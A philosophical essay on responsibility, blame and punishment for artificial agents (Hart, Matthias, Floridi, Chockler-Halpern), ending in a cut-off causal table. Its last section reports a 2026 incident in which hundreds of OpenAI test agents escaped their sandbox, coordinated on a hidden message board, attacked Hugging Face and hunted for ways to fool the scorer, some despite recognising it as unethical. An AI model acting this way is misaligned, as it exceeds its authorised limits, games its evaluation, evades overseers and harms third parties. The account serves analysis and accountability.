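# Holding artificial agents responsible: causation, repair, blame and punishment

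## What it means to hold someone responsible

Moral philosophy and law both deal with responsibility for artificial agents. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that senses its surroundings, acts without step-by-step instruction and can change how it acts. When such a system causes harm, the injured people and the courts want to know who is responsible. Some philosophers hold that only the humans who built, sold or used the machine can be responsible. Others would hold the machine itself responsible in some limited sense, and a few think a machine could one day be a person, with duties and rights of its own.

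Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "responsible" for several relations between someone and an outcome. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines: having caused a thing, having the duties of a role, being liable for it, and having the capacities of a responsible person. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain.

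### A driver whose brakes fail

A woman driving down a hill presses the brake pedal, and it sinks to the floor. Her car hits a cyclist. She is causally responsible for the injury, which means only that she was a cause of it. The mechanic who soldered the brake line badly is also causally responsible, and so is the brake line.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position. A car's owner has to keep it roadworthy, and a mechanic has to do repairs properly, whether or not an accident happens.

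Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, repair it or undergo punishment for it, and the law sometimes imposes that duty on people who did nothing wrong. The Supreme Court of California once ruled on a brake failure in a car whose owner had used two independent contractors to repair and inspect the brakes. The court held that the owner's own care was not a sufficient defence. The owner also had to show that the failure did not come from the negligence of anyone hired to do the work. A careful owner can therefore owe damages for a contractor's negligence.

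People are morally responsible for what they did if they are fitting targets of praise or blame for it. Suppose a car's brakes fail and someone is injured. If a garage had passed the brakes that morning, few people would blame the driver, though she would still be a cause of the injury and might still have to pay. If she had heard the brakes grinding for a month and ignored them, blame would fit. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, but that involvement can be loose. A garage owner who ordered the mechanic to skip the final test would meet this condition without having touched the car.

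### Knowledge, control and freedom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for responsibility that most accounts share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to choose how to act. These conditions separate the unlucky driver from the negligent one. The unlucky driver, whose brakes had just been inspected, lacked the knowledge, and once the pedal had sunk she also lacked control.

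Ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have known better, and what they could have known changes with experience. The same entry describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, code that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would now accept the excuse that he didn't foresee this, but hardly anyone had experience of such code at the time, so it is less clear that he was negligent.

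Philosophers disagree most about freedom. A computer program seems the clearest case of something that could not have done otherwise, but the same holds for people if determinism is true, so that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, was meant to show that someone can be responsible without having had an alternative. Jones is considering an action. Black wants him to do it, and can force the result by interfering with his deliberation if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides on his own to go ahead, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can be sure what Jones will do. If some earlier sign guarantees it, the example assumes determinism, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility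 will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built an account of control on cases of this kind. They hold that an agent is responsible when the process behind the act is the agent's own and responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. A hypnotised person isn't responsible, because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. On their account, a machine that only follows its program could still be responsible, depending on whether anything in it responds to moral reasons.

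In a story by Susan Wolf, JoJo is raised by his father, a sadistic dictator, and becomes the same sort of tyrant, fully endorsing his own cruel desires. Wolf argues that blaming him may be unfair, because his upbringing left him unable to recognise the moral reasons against cruelty. Other philosophers reply that the contempt he shows his victims is his own, and that this is enough to make him blameworthy.

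The word "autonomy" also causes confusion, because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for long periods in unpredictable surroundings without human intervention. Philosophers usually mean that someone acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own. A machine may be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without being at all autonomous in the philosophical sense.

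### Attributing, asking and sanctioning

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability, which Neil Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it, where a sanction is any disadvantage attached to breaking a rule. Only accountability depends on fairness, so JoJo's cruelty may be attributable to him even if it would be unfair to make him suffer for it.

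David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability, which is openness to the demand to give one's reasons and have them judged. In a later book, Shoemaker tied attributability to an agent's character, answerability to their judgment, and accountability to their regard for others, so someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Responsibility from the Margins*). People might call the driver who turned up the radio a careless person, ask her why she kept driving, or get angry at her and fine her.

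In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title, Angela Smith (2012) argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, rather than three. On her view, people are responsible for whatever it makes sense to ask them to justify. We can ask someone to explain why she is short, but it makes no sense to ask her to justify it. For Smith, what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

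Smith may well be right about adult humans, in whom the relevant capacities usually come together. In machines they might come apart, and then Shoemaker's separation is the more useful tool: one can imagine a system that gives reasons for what it did and has nothing that a sanction could touch. Her contrast between explaining and justifying carries over as well. An engineer can explain why a thermostat switched on, but nobody asks the thermostat to defend its decision. (Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use "accountability" for something much thinner than any of this, namely being the source of a morally assessable effect.)

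Philosophers have long disagreed about what blame is for. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of other people's will towards us. We resent an injury inflicted out of contempt in a way that we don't resent the same injury done by accident. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask about "the correct point of application of the motive", meaning the point where reward and punishment must act to change future conduct. R. Jay Wallace objects that such a view leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a person for a past wrong. Any system whose choices incentives can shape is a candidate for responsibility on Schlick's view, whereas on Strawson's it would need a will that can be good or ill towards others.

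### What punishment is for

Punishment is narrower than sanction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), punishment is intended to be a burden and expresses condemnation. Taxes are not punishment because the burden is not their purpose. A parking ticket may deter without condemning anyone, so it is a sanction but not a punishment. Repair differs from both. It means making good the damage and changing, restricting or removing a system so that the harm does not recur, as when a mechanic replaces a car's brake line.

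Punishment is deliberately unpleasant, so it needs a justification, and philosophers have offered several. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* distinguishes them by how each is meant to work, and we can infer from this what each requires of the agent being punished.

| Purpose | How it is meant to work | What it needs from the one punished |
|---|---|---|
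| Desert | The wrongdoer bears a burden in proportion to the wrong | Blameworthiness, and a condition that the burden can make worse |
| Deterrence | The threat gives a self-interested reason not to offend | Aversion to the burden, and the ability to foresee it and choose accordingly |
| Reform | The treatment reshapes moral motives and dispositions | Motives that the treatment can reach |
| Incapacitation | Confinement takes away the opportunity to offend | Nothing, so long as the restriction holds |
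| Expressing condemnation | The burden conveys that the act was wrong | Understanding, if the message is for the offender |

Some theorists deny that incapacitation is a punitive aim because it requires so little of its target. Confinement can stop a tiger from doing harm just as it can stop a thief. Incapacitating a machine is hard to distinguish from repairing it.

Punishment can deter the offender from offending again, or deter others from doing the same. It can deter others even if the offender feels nothing, as long as those others expect that they would mind the same treatment. Neither kind of deterrence works well on impulsive people, and the evidence reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the sentence.

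The philosopher R. A. Duff considers condemnation central to punishment. He thinks a just punishment is meant to get the offender to think about the wrong, repent and make amends, with hard treatment serving as a kind of secular penance. Critics ask why a formal conviction without prison would not be condemnation enough. Other theorists think the message of condemnation is mainly for the community, so the offender's understanding matters less.

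Desert is harder to define because its defenders disagree about what wrongdoers deserve. Some say it is suffering. Others say it is the loss of an unfair advantage, which offenders gain by benefiting from other people's self-restraint without restraining themselves. The second view puts less weight on suffering, but it assumes an agent for whom obeying the law is a burden.

Punishment might also prevent private revenge by satisfying people who want to see wrongdoers suffer. The trouble is that this effect doesn't depend on anything about the one punished, not even guilt. H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who frames an innocent man because nothing else will prevent a riot. If only good results justify punishment, the sheriff seems to have done the right thing.

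### Agents, patients and sentience

A moral agent can do right or wrong. A moral patient is someone or something that others can wrong. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, is the usual reason for counting a creature as a patient.

Whether something can be wronged, whether it caused harm and whether it is fit for blame are separate questions. A small child can be wronged, and can cause a good deal of damage, before it is fit for moral blame. Dogs feel pain and pleasure, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that we do not hold a dog responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. Conversely, people blame companies and courts fine them, though a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff and owners.

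According to the chapter, groups and organisations can be morally responsible, but nothing can be responsible unless other people's reactions can affect it, physically or mentally, and present machines fail this condition. These claims are consistent only if a company can meet the condition through its members, which a machine cannot do because it has no members.

A robot that yells when it falls downstairs has not proved that it feels pain. But the chapter describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one, over a month, with microchips that do exactly the same work. It uses this case to argue only that it would be hasty to call machine pain nonsense. Even a machine that felt pain might not be a moral agent, just as a dog can feel pain without being one.

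### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with machines that do not learn. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual, even an unwritten one like the candle's, specifies what the device will do. The operator therefore gains control of the device, and the responsibility that goes with control.

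Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In a second case, the vehicle learns to steer itself, using stored video images of the ground it has crossed and an estimate of how hard each stretch was. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

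In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted that wait. In a third example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Systems that learn by trial and error while in use have to make errors, so a better programmer could not have prevented all of their mistakes. Matthias concluded that no human has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to bear responsibility for them. If the machine cannot bear it either, there is a responsibility gap.

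In Matthias's cases, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. This distinguishes them from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a disaster that it is hard to divide the blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

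*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that humans are still responsible, and that developers who cannot predict what their system will decide have to think even harder beforehand about what might go wrong. Known unpredictability is a warning, as a month of grinding brakes is. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper notice of the dangers. But he also thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones could not do the work. That is a good reply for one of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, but a poor one for a robot dog in a family's flat. The law could also make somebody pay regardless of personal fault, as the Californian court did with the brakes, which would compensate for the damage without settling who is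 to blame.

Another answer is that the machine is responsible in a limited sense. It might be the source of a wrong, give reasons for what it did, or change its conduct when corrected, without being fit for punishment. A machine that met every condition for responsibility would be a full moral agent, which is roughly what people have in mind when they think a machine could be a person.

It is also possible that nobody is responsible. Societies already accept this for pure accidents and spread the cost through taxes and insurance. According to the Cambridge chapter, a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a problem even if one existed. By contrast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons should not be used in war if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

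## An email filter that is accountable without having a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think a machine can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. They argued this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), and Floridi reworked the argument in *The Morality of Artificial Agents*, a chapter of his 2013 book *The Ethics of Information*. They call the position "mind-less morality" because it leaves out free will, feelings and mental states.

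One of their examples is an email filter that separates wanted from unwanted messages, learns its user's preferences, and lets the user review its performance at any time. If it throws away a job offer, they consider the filter accountable for the loss, in their thin sense that it was the source.

### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An agent is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. An email filter does this by taking in mail and sending it out sorted. An agent is autonomous if it can change its internal state without directly responding to anything outside. A filter might do this by rebuilding its list of suspect senders overnight, when no mail is arriving. An agent is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A filter that binned a newsletter on Monday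 may deliver the next issue on Friday because the user has since rescued two old issues from the bin.

Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than what engineers or philosophers usually mean by the word, since even a pendulum has it. Floridi's chapter applies the three criteria, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, to what a video camera would show in thirty seconds. A rock meets none of them, a pendulum is only autonomous, and a postbox is only interactive. A thermostat interacts and adapts but isn't autonomous. A woman called Alice meets all three criteria.

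For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. He explains good and evil through his own metaphysics, in which evil is an increase in "metaphysical entropy", roughly the damage or destruction of anything that exists, considered as information. A reader could reject the metaphysics, substitute an ordinary notion of harm, and still follow the rest of the argument.

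Floridi then imagines two agents, H and W, working in a hospital. Both take in data about a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. He argues that an observer who can't tell which is which has to count both as moral agents.

### What the observer can see

This test depends on how much the observer knows. Floridi and Sanders call the set of features that someone chooses to observe a "level of abstraction", and they hold that a system is an agent only relative to such a level. Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a machine described by Donald Michie in 1961 that uses matchboxes to play noughts and crosses.

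Menace has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the right box, draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead drawn for each move. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour for each one drawn, and after a win, four. Over many games the losing moves disappear from the boxes, until Menace never loses.

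Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent but cannot see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who opens the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random, and that only the contents of the boxes change. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

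The email filter is likewise an agent to a user who sees only the mail going in and coming out, but not to an engineer who reads the code. Floridi points out that most modern software hides its code from its users, so the user's level is a natural choice.

Several critics think the argument goes wrong here. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* separates the user's view of a program from the designer's. If a program runs on a table of rules that it cannot modify, a designer can see that it differs from a human agent. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object more generally to making moral agency depend on the level of abstraction that someone happens to choose.

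Floridi replies that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that the purpose is what needs defending. That seems fair for a word like "agent", which sciences can use in different ways. It is less convincing when someone wants to know who is accountable for a lost job offer, because the customer and the company look at the filter for different purposes and only the company can read the code. A company could make its filter a moral agent for its customers by keeping the code secret.

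### Twelve messages in a thousand

Floridi and Sanders also define what makes an agent morally good or bad, using a threshold function that takes the values of all the observed features and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. The agent is morally good if the function never exceeds the tolerance, and morally bad if it does.

For the email filter, Floridi suggests using the percentage of messages it misfiles, counting both wanted mail that it blocks and junk that it lets through. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and the filter misfiles 12 messages out of 1,000:

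12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

This is more than 1%, so the filter is morally bad. If it had misfiled 10, it would have been exactly at the tolerance and therefore morally good, though each of those 10 misfilings would still have been a bad action. Floridi considers calling the filter bad for even one mistake, but thinks a fixed percentage is more realistic for a program that keeps adapting.

The definition leaves people a lot to decide. It requires the value to stay within the tolerance at all times, but a new filter that misfiles its first message has an error rate of 100%, so somebody has to allow a learning period. In Floridi's example, an imagined version of Menace that supplies the opponent in a computer game behaves unethically only if it still loses after enough practice. Somebody also has to choose the sample size, because a filter whose long-run error rate is exactly 1% will, by chance, misfile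 12 or more messages in about three out of every ten batches of a thousand.

A plain percentage also treats twelve advertisements that reach the inbox as equal to twelve job offers that don't. The definition would allow a different function that gives more weight to lost job offers. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a similar difficulty for any program that works from a proxy for morality. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she imagines a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer. The machine would then wrongly rule out vaccinating children, because it makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be cases nobody thought of.

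Floridi accepts that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. If they raise it to 2%, the same filter with the same 12 errors becomes morally good. He doubts that anyone could write such a formula for human beings, whose thresholds are usually set by consensus and are only partly numerical. The formula is useful for machines because it lets people state exactly what they expect of a program and check whether they are getting it. But nobody calls a brake pad immoral when it fails a manufacturer's quality standard, which serves much the same purpose.

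### The source of a harm and the blame for it

Floridi considers the objections that a machine has no goals, no intentions, no freedom and no responsibility. He answers most of them quickly. He says programmers can give a program goals. Nobody has guaranteed access to anyone's intentions, he argues, so we should judge humans too by whether they "play the 'moral game'". He thinks an adaptive program is free enough because it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, though most people who worry about free will want a good deal more.

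Floridi thinks that only the lack of responsibility is a serious objection, and he concedes much of it, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. But he replies that identifying the source of a harm is different from judging whether that source deserves blame. He allows that his opponents may see this difference and still believe there is no point in identifying a moral agent unless we can go on to ask what it deserves. He answers that people make moral judgements about agents who are not responsible, and that they are right to.

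Parents judge the behaviour of small children morally long before the children are responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person has done something good, and the people it helped may be grateful, but for the dog it was a game. In the Greek myth, Oedipus tries not to kill his father or marry his mother, but unknowingly does both. Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility". Oedipus doesn't deserve blame, yet he is still the source of the evil, and Floridi considers this tension part of tragedy.

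These examples show that people can separate the source of a harm from the blame for it, but they are less helpful for thinking about filters. Parents correct a child partly because the child will one day be responsible, and Floridi allows that children may be an exception for this reason. Oedipus understands what he has done and blinds himself. The dog is the closest to a filter, but it enjoys the game and wants the reward. Each of them has feelings, which may be why moral language seems natural in their case.

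### Censure as repair

If it makes no sense to blame the filter, its makers can still change it. Floridi says that re-engineering a machine is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. The engineers who raise the banks want to stop the next flood. They are not condemning the river for the last one, and the river has no feelings for them to hurt. He adds that re-engineering a person could be a rather nasty punishment. The same kind of procedure can therefore be a punishment for one agent and maintenance for another, depending on whether the agent has a psychology that it could affect. (Whether repair could ever wrong a machine is a further question, about its rights.)

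Floridi still speaks of "censure" for artificial agents, and he bases its three steps on how societies treat people who break the rules. He notes that antivirus software already offers similar steps.

| For a human being | For an artificial agent | In antivirus software |
|---|---|---|
| Mild social censure, to monitor and change behaviour | Monitoring and modification | Notification or repair |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Quarantine |
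| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup | Deletion, with or without a backup |

The maker of the email filter could first retrain it and count its errors over another thousand messages. If that failed, the maker could restrict it to sorting test messages, and finally delete it. Floridi also suggests that societies may one day want agencies to police artificial agents. He thinks nearly all the ethical guidelines of the ACM, a professional association for computing, would make sense for programs too. Applying the rule that violators lose their membership would then require a list of member programs, from which someone could remove offenders.

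Censuring the filter serves only some of the purposes of censuring a person. Modifying and isolating the filter can prevent further errors. Deleting it will not deter other filters, because they don't fear deletion, although it might make their manufacturers more careful. None of these steps can make the filter understand that it did wrong. Most people would therefore describe Floridi's "censure" as repair, or at most incapacitation.

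Software also raises a problem that human offenders do not, because a program can have many copies. Floridi asks whether to censure only the copy that did the harm (the token) or every copy (the type). Antivirus software removes infected files one at a time, but the user wants to be rid of every instance of the virus. If all the copies behave identically, any reason to delete one applies to the rest.

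Learning programs may not behave identically. Imagine that a company has installed its filter for 1,000 people, and that one copy has an error rate of 1.2%. If the fault is in the code that the company shipped, the other 999 copies probably have it too. If this copy picked up a strange habit from one user's corrections, the rest may be well within the tolerance. The ability to learn is what makes the filter an agent for Floridi, and it also makes one copy's behaviour a poor guide to the others'. The company would have to test them. (The law has a related difficulty in deciding what counts as one AI.)

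### Pride, shame and zombies

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma holds that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he describes agents as beings that perform acts because of their intentions. A dog is an agent, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma finds it reasonable to think that all of this presupposes consciousness. He also thinks that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings who can feel things like pride and shame. According to *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh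 2009), Himma's fuller argument is that punishment requires the possibility of producing "an unpleasant mental state".

Part of this disagreement is about words. Floridi agrees that praising or blaming a program is ridiculous, and by "censure" he means maintenance, which requires neither pride nor shame. But Himma also says that moral standards are meant to guide the behaviour of those subject to them. An email filter adjusts to its user's corrections, and may adjust to the tolerance if given it, but it cannot understand that losing a job offer matters to anybody. By Himma's criteria, it lacks knowledge of right and wrong, even setting aside whether it is conscious.

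Véliz compares algorithms to zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray a friend as a person would, but it would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. Véliz argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires some experience of pain. If a robot carries a stranger's shopping, it does so because it was instructed to, not because the stranger's arms are sore. She says that the "values" of a machine that feels nothing are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. An email filter's 1% tolerance for misfiled mail fits this description.

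She also rejects separating being the source of an action from being open to blame for it. In her view, to identify someone as a moral agent is to say that they are a fitting target of praise or blame. She doesn't think the independence that Floridi and Sanders call autonomy suggests agency, because tornadoes also operate without human help.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the claim that moral agency requires consciousness, arguing that a robot could in principle act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without having any experiences. Suppose such a being, a "zombie", harms someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why, and offers the victim compensation. Semler doubts that we should refuse to hold it responsible just because it doesn't know what pain feels like. Semler replies to Véliz that people can understand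 why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what the octopus feels. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no being of this kind exists.

Semler calls criteria like those of Floridi and Sanders "highly revisionary" and says that people who use such a wide definition need to justify it. Cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents by Semler's standards. An email filter is presumably not one either, because it has no moral concepts and gives no moral reasons. One can therefore reject mind-less morality without taking a view on whether machines are conscious.

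### More than a cause of harm?

Floridi's term excludes some causes of harm. A badly soldered brake line that injures a cyclist is not a moral agent, because it isn't interactive, autonomous or adaptable. A mechanic who has replaced a brake line can test it and return the car, but a filter that passes its test today may learn something tomorrow that makes it fail. Someone has to keep watching it and check each copy separately.

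It is harder to explain why this makes the filter a moral agent rather than just a cause of harm that learns. Floridi's own example of a river shows the difficulty. A river cuts its channel, and the channel's shape affects how the next flood runs, so the river's past interactions change how it behaves. It may look adaptable to an observer who watches for a century. Floridi could reply that an observer who knew enough physics would see fixed laws at work. But an engineer who reads the filter's code also sees fixed rules, yet the filter is still supposed to be an agent.

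Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that the three criteria describe behaviour, not action. We can explain all behaviour by its causes, but we explain an action by the agent's reasons, as when someone drinks a glass of milk because she believes it will quench her thirst. A program that screens job applicants may make decisions of great moral importance without any grasp of justice. Brey (2014) uses a more modest term, "moral factors", for components of a network that have moral implications. The email filter is clearly a moral factor. Calling it one allows people to examine, criticise and change the filter without suggesting that it has done anything wrong.

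Floridi's best answer is that we can no longer always find a human who is accountable for a harm. Teams write software using components from elsewhere, managers and testers shape the result, other people maintain it for years, and programs generate some of the code. If people accept the program as a source of harm, they can correct it at once, without first finding someone to blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Floridi and Sanders expect that this would make people "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost". Correcting the program would not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described, since there would still be nobody to blame.

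The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who design and use computers, without whom the machines would do nothing. Véliz fears that it would excuse those people and encourage them to be reckless. Their fears don't follow from the definition, because a harm can have more than one source, and a company that released a carelessly built filter would be accountable along with it. But Floridi also says that nobody is morally responsible for something without being its source. If a company could persuade people that the filter was the only source of the lost job offer, it would escape responsibility altogether.

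Floridi's three steps also leave out compensation, which is normally part of repair. Retraining, disconnecting or deleting the filter may protect future job offers, but it does not make up for the one already lost. The person who missed that offer can seek compensation only from other people or a company.

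## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

When an email filter loses a job offer, the only possible sources of the harm are the filter, its maker and its user, but some harms have hundreds of possible sources. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but no human had told them to attack.

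### The test and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its AI models could break into software. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. An agent here is one run of an AI model on one task, so thousands of agents can share the same trained model. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability, and it relied on a sealed test environment to prevent harm.

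METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions stated clearly that an agent should use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined the attack, in which agents left the test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems and copied private data.

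Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag by cheating. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their results.

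METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Other agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

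Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the process behind these acts responds to moral reasons in an understandable pattern. The refusals suggest that moral reasons sometimes made a difference. But the agents were largely copies of one AI model, and copies that wrote much the same objection then did opposite things. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack.

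The evidence about the agents' motives is also weaker than the evidence about their actions. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. It warns that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

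### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that agents had also taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

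Agents set up a new message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face still didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

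On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside the company. Staff investigated, compared findings with Hugging Face on 20 July, and realised that both companies were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

The accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, its alarm on 19 July started the investigation, and information from Hugging Face helped to confirm the link. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in days before OpenAI did.

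### From one cause to many

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. But for the badly soldered brake line, the car would not have hit the cyclist, so the soldering was a cause. The test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two people each throw a lit match into a dry barn, and either match alone would have burned it down. The barn would still have burned if either match had been missing, so by the but-for test, neither match caused the fire.

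Causal models help with such cases. A causal model consists of variables, which stand for things that might or might not have happened, and equations, which show how some variables depend on others. In the barn, let A and B be 1 if the first and second person throw a match, and 0 if they don't. The fire F is then:

F = max(A, B)

Changing a variable and recalculating the result shows what would have happened otherwise. Changing A to 0 leaves F at 1, because B is still 1.

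Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used models of this kind to define causation more broadly. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted change to the other variables. If B is set to 0, the fire depends on A, so the first match was a cause. The second was too, by the same reasoning. The definition restricts which changes are permitted because it would otherwise count a stone thrown at an already broken window as a cause of the break.

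In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this definition into a measure. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. For each match in the barn, k is 1, so each scores 1/2.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, one voter could have switched sides without affecting the result. Five others would have to switch first, making the vote 6–5, before the result depended on hers:

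1 ÷ (5 + 1) = 1/6

If the candidate wins 6–5, the result already depends on each voter in the majority. No other changes are needed, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

These scores do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 for the eleven voters in the first election and 6 for the six voters in the second. The scores also measure only causal responsibility, so a voter's score is the same whether the winner turns out to be good or bad.

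### Seven hundred agents

A simplified causal model can show how the measure applies to the attack on Hugging Face. This is an illustration, not a finding about what happened. Suppose that all 700 agents ran on one AI model, and that any one of them could have carried out the attack alone. Let D be 1 if OpenAI decides to run the test, M be 1 if it uses this AI model, and A₁ to A₇₀₀ be 1 for each agent that joins in. The attack H is then:

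H = D × M × max(A₁, …, A₇₀₀)

| Cause | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to run the test | 0 | 1 |
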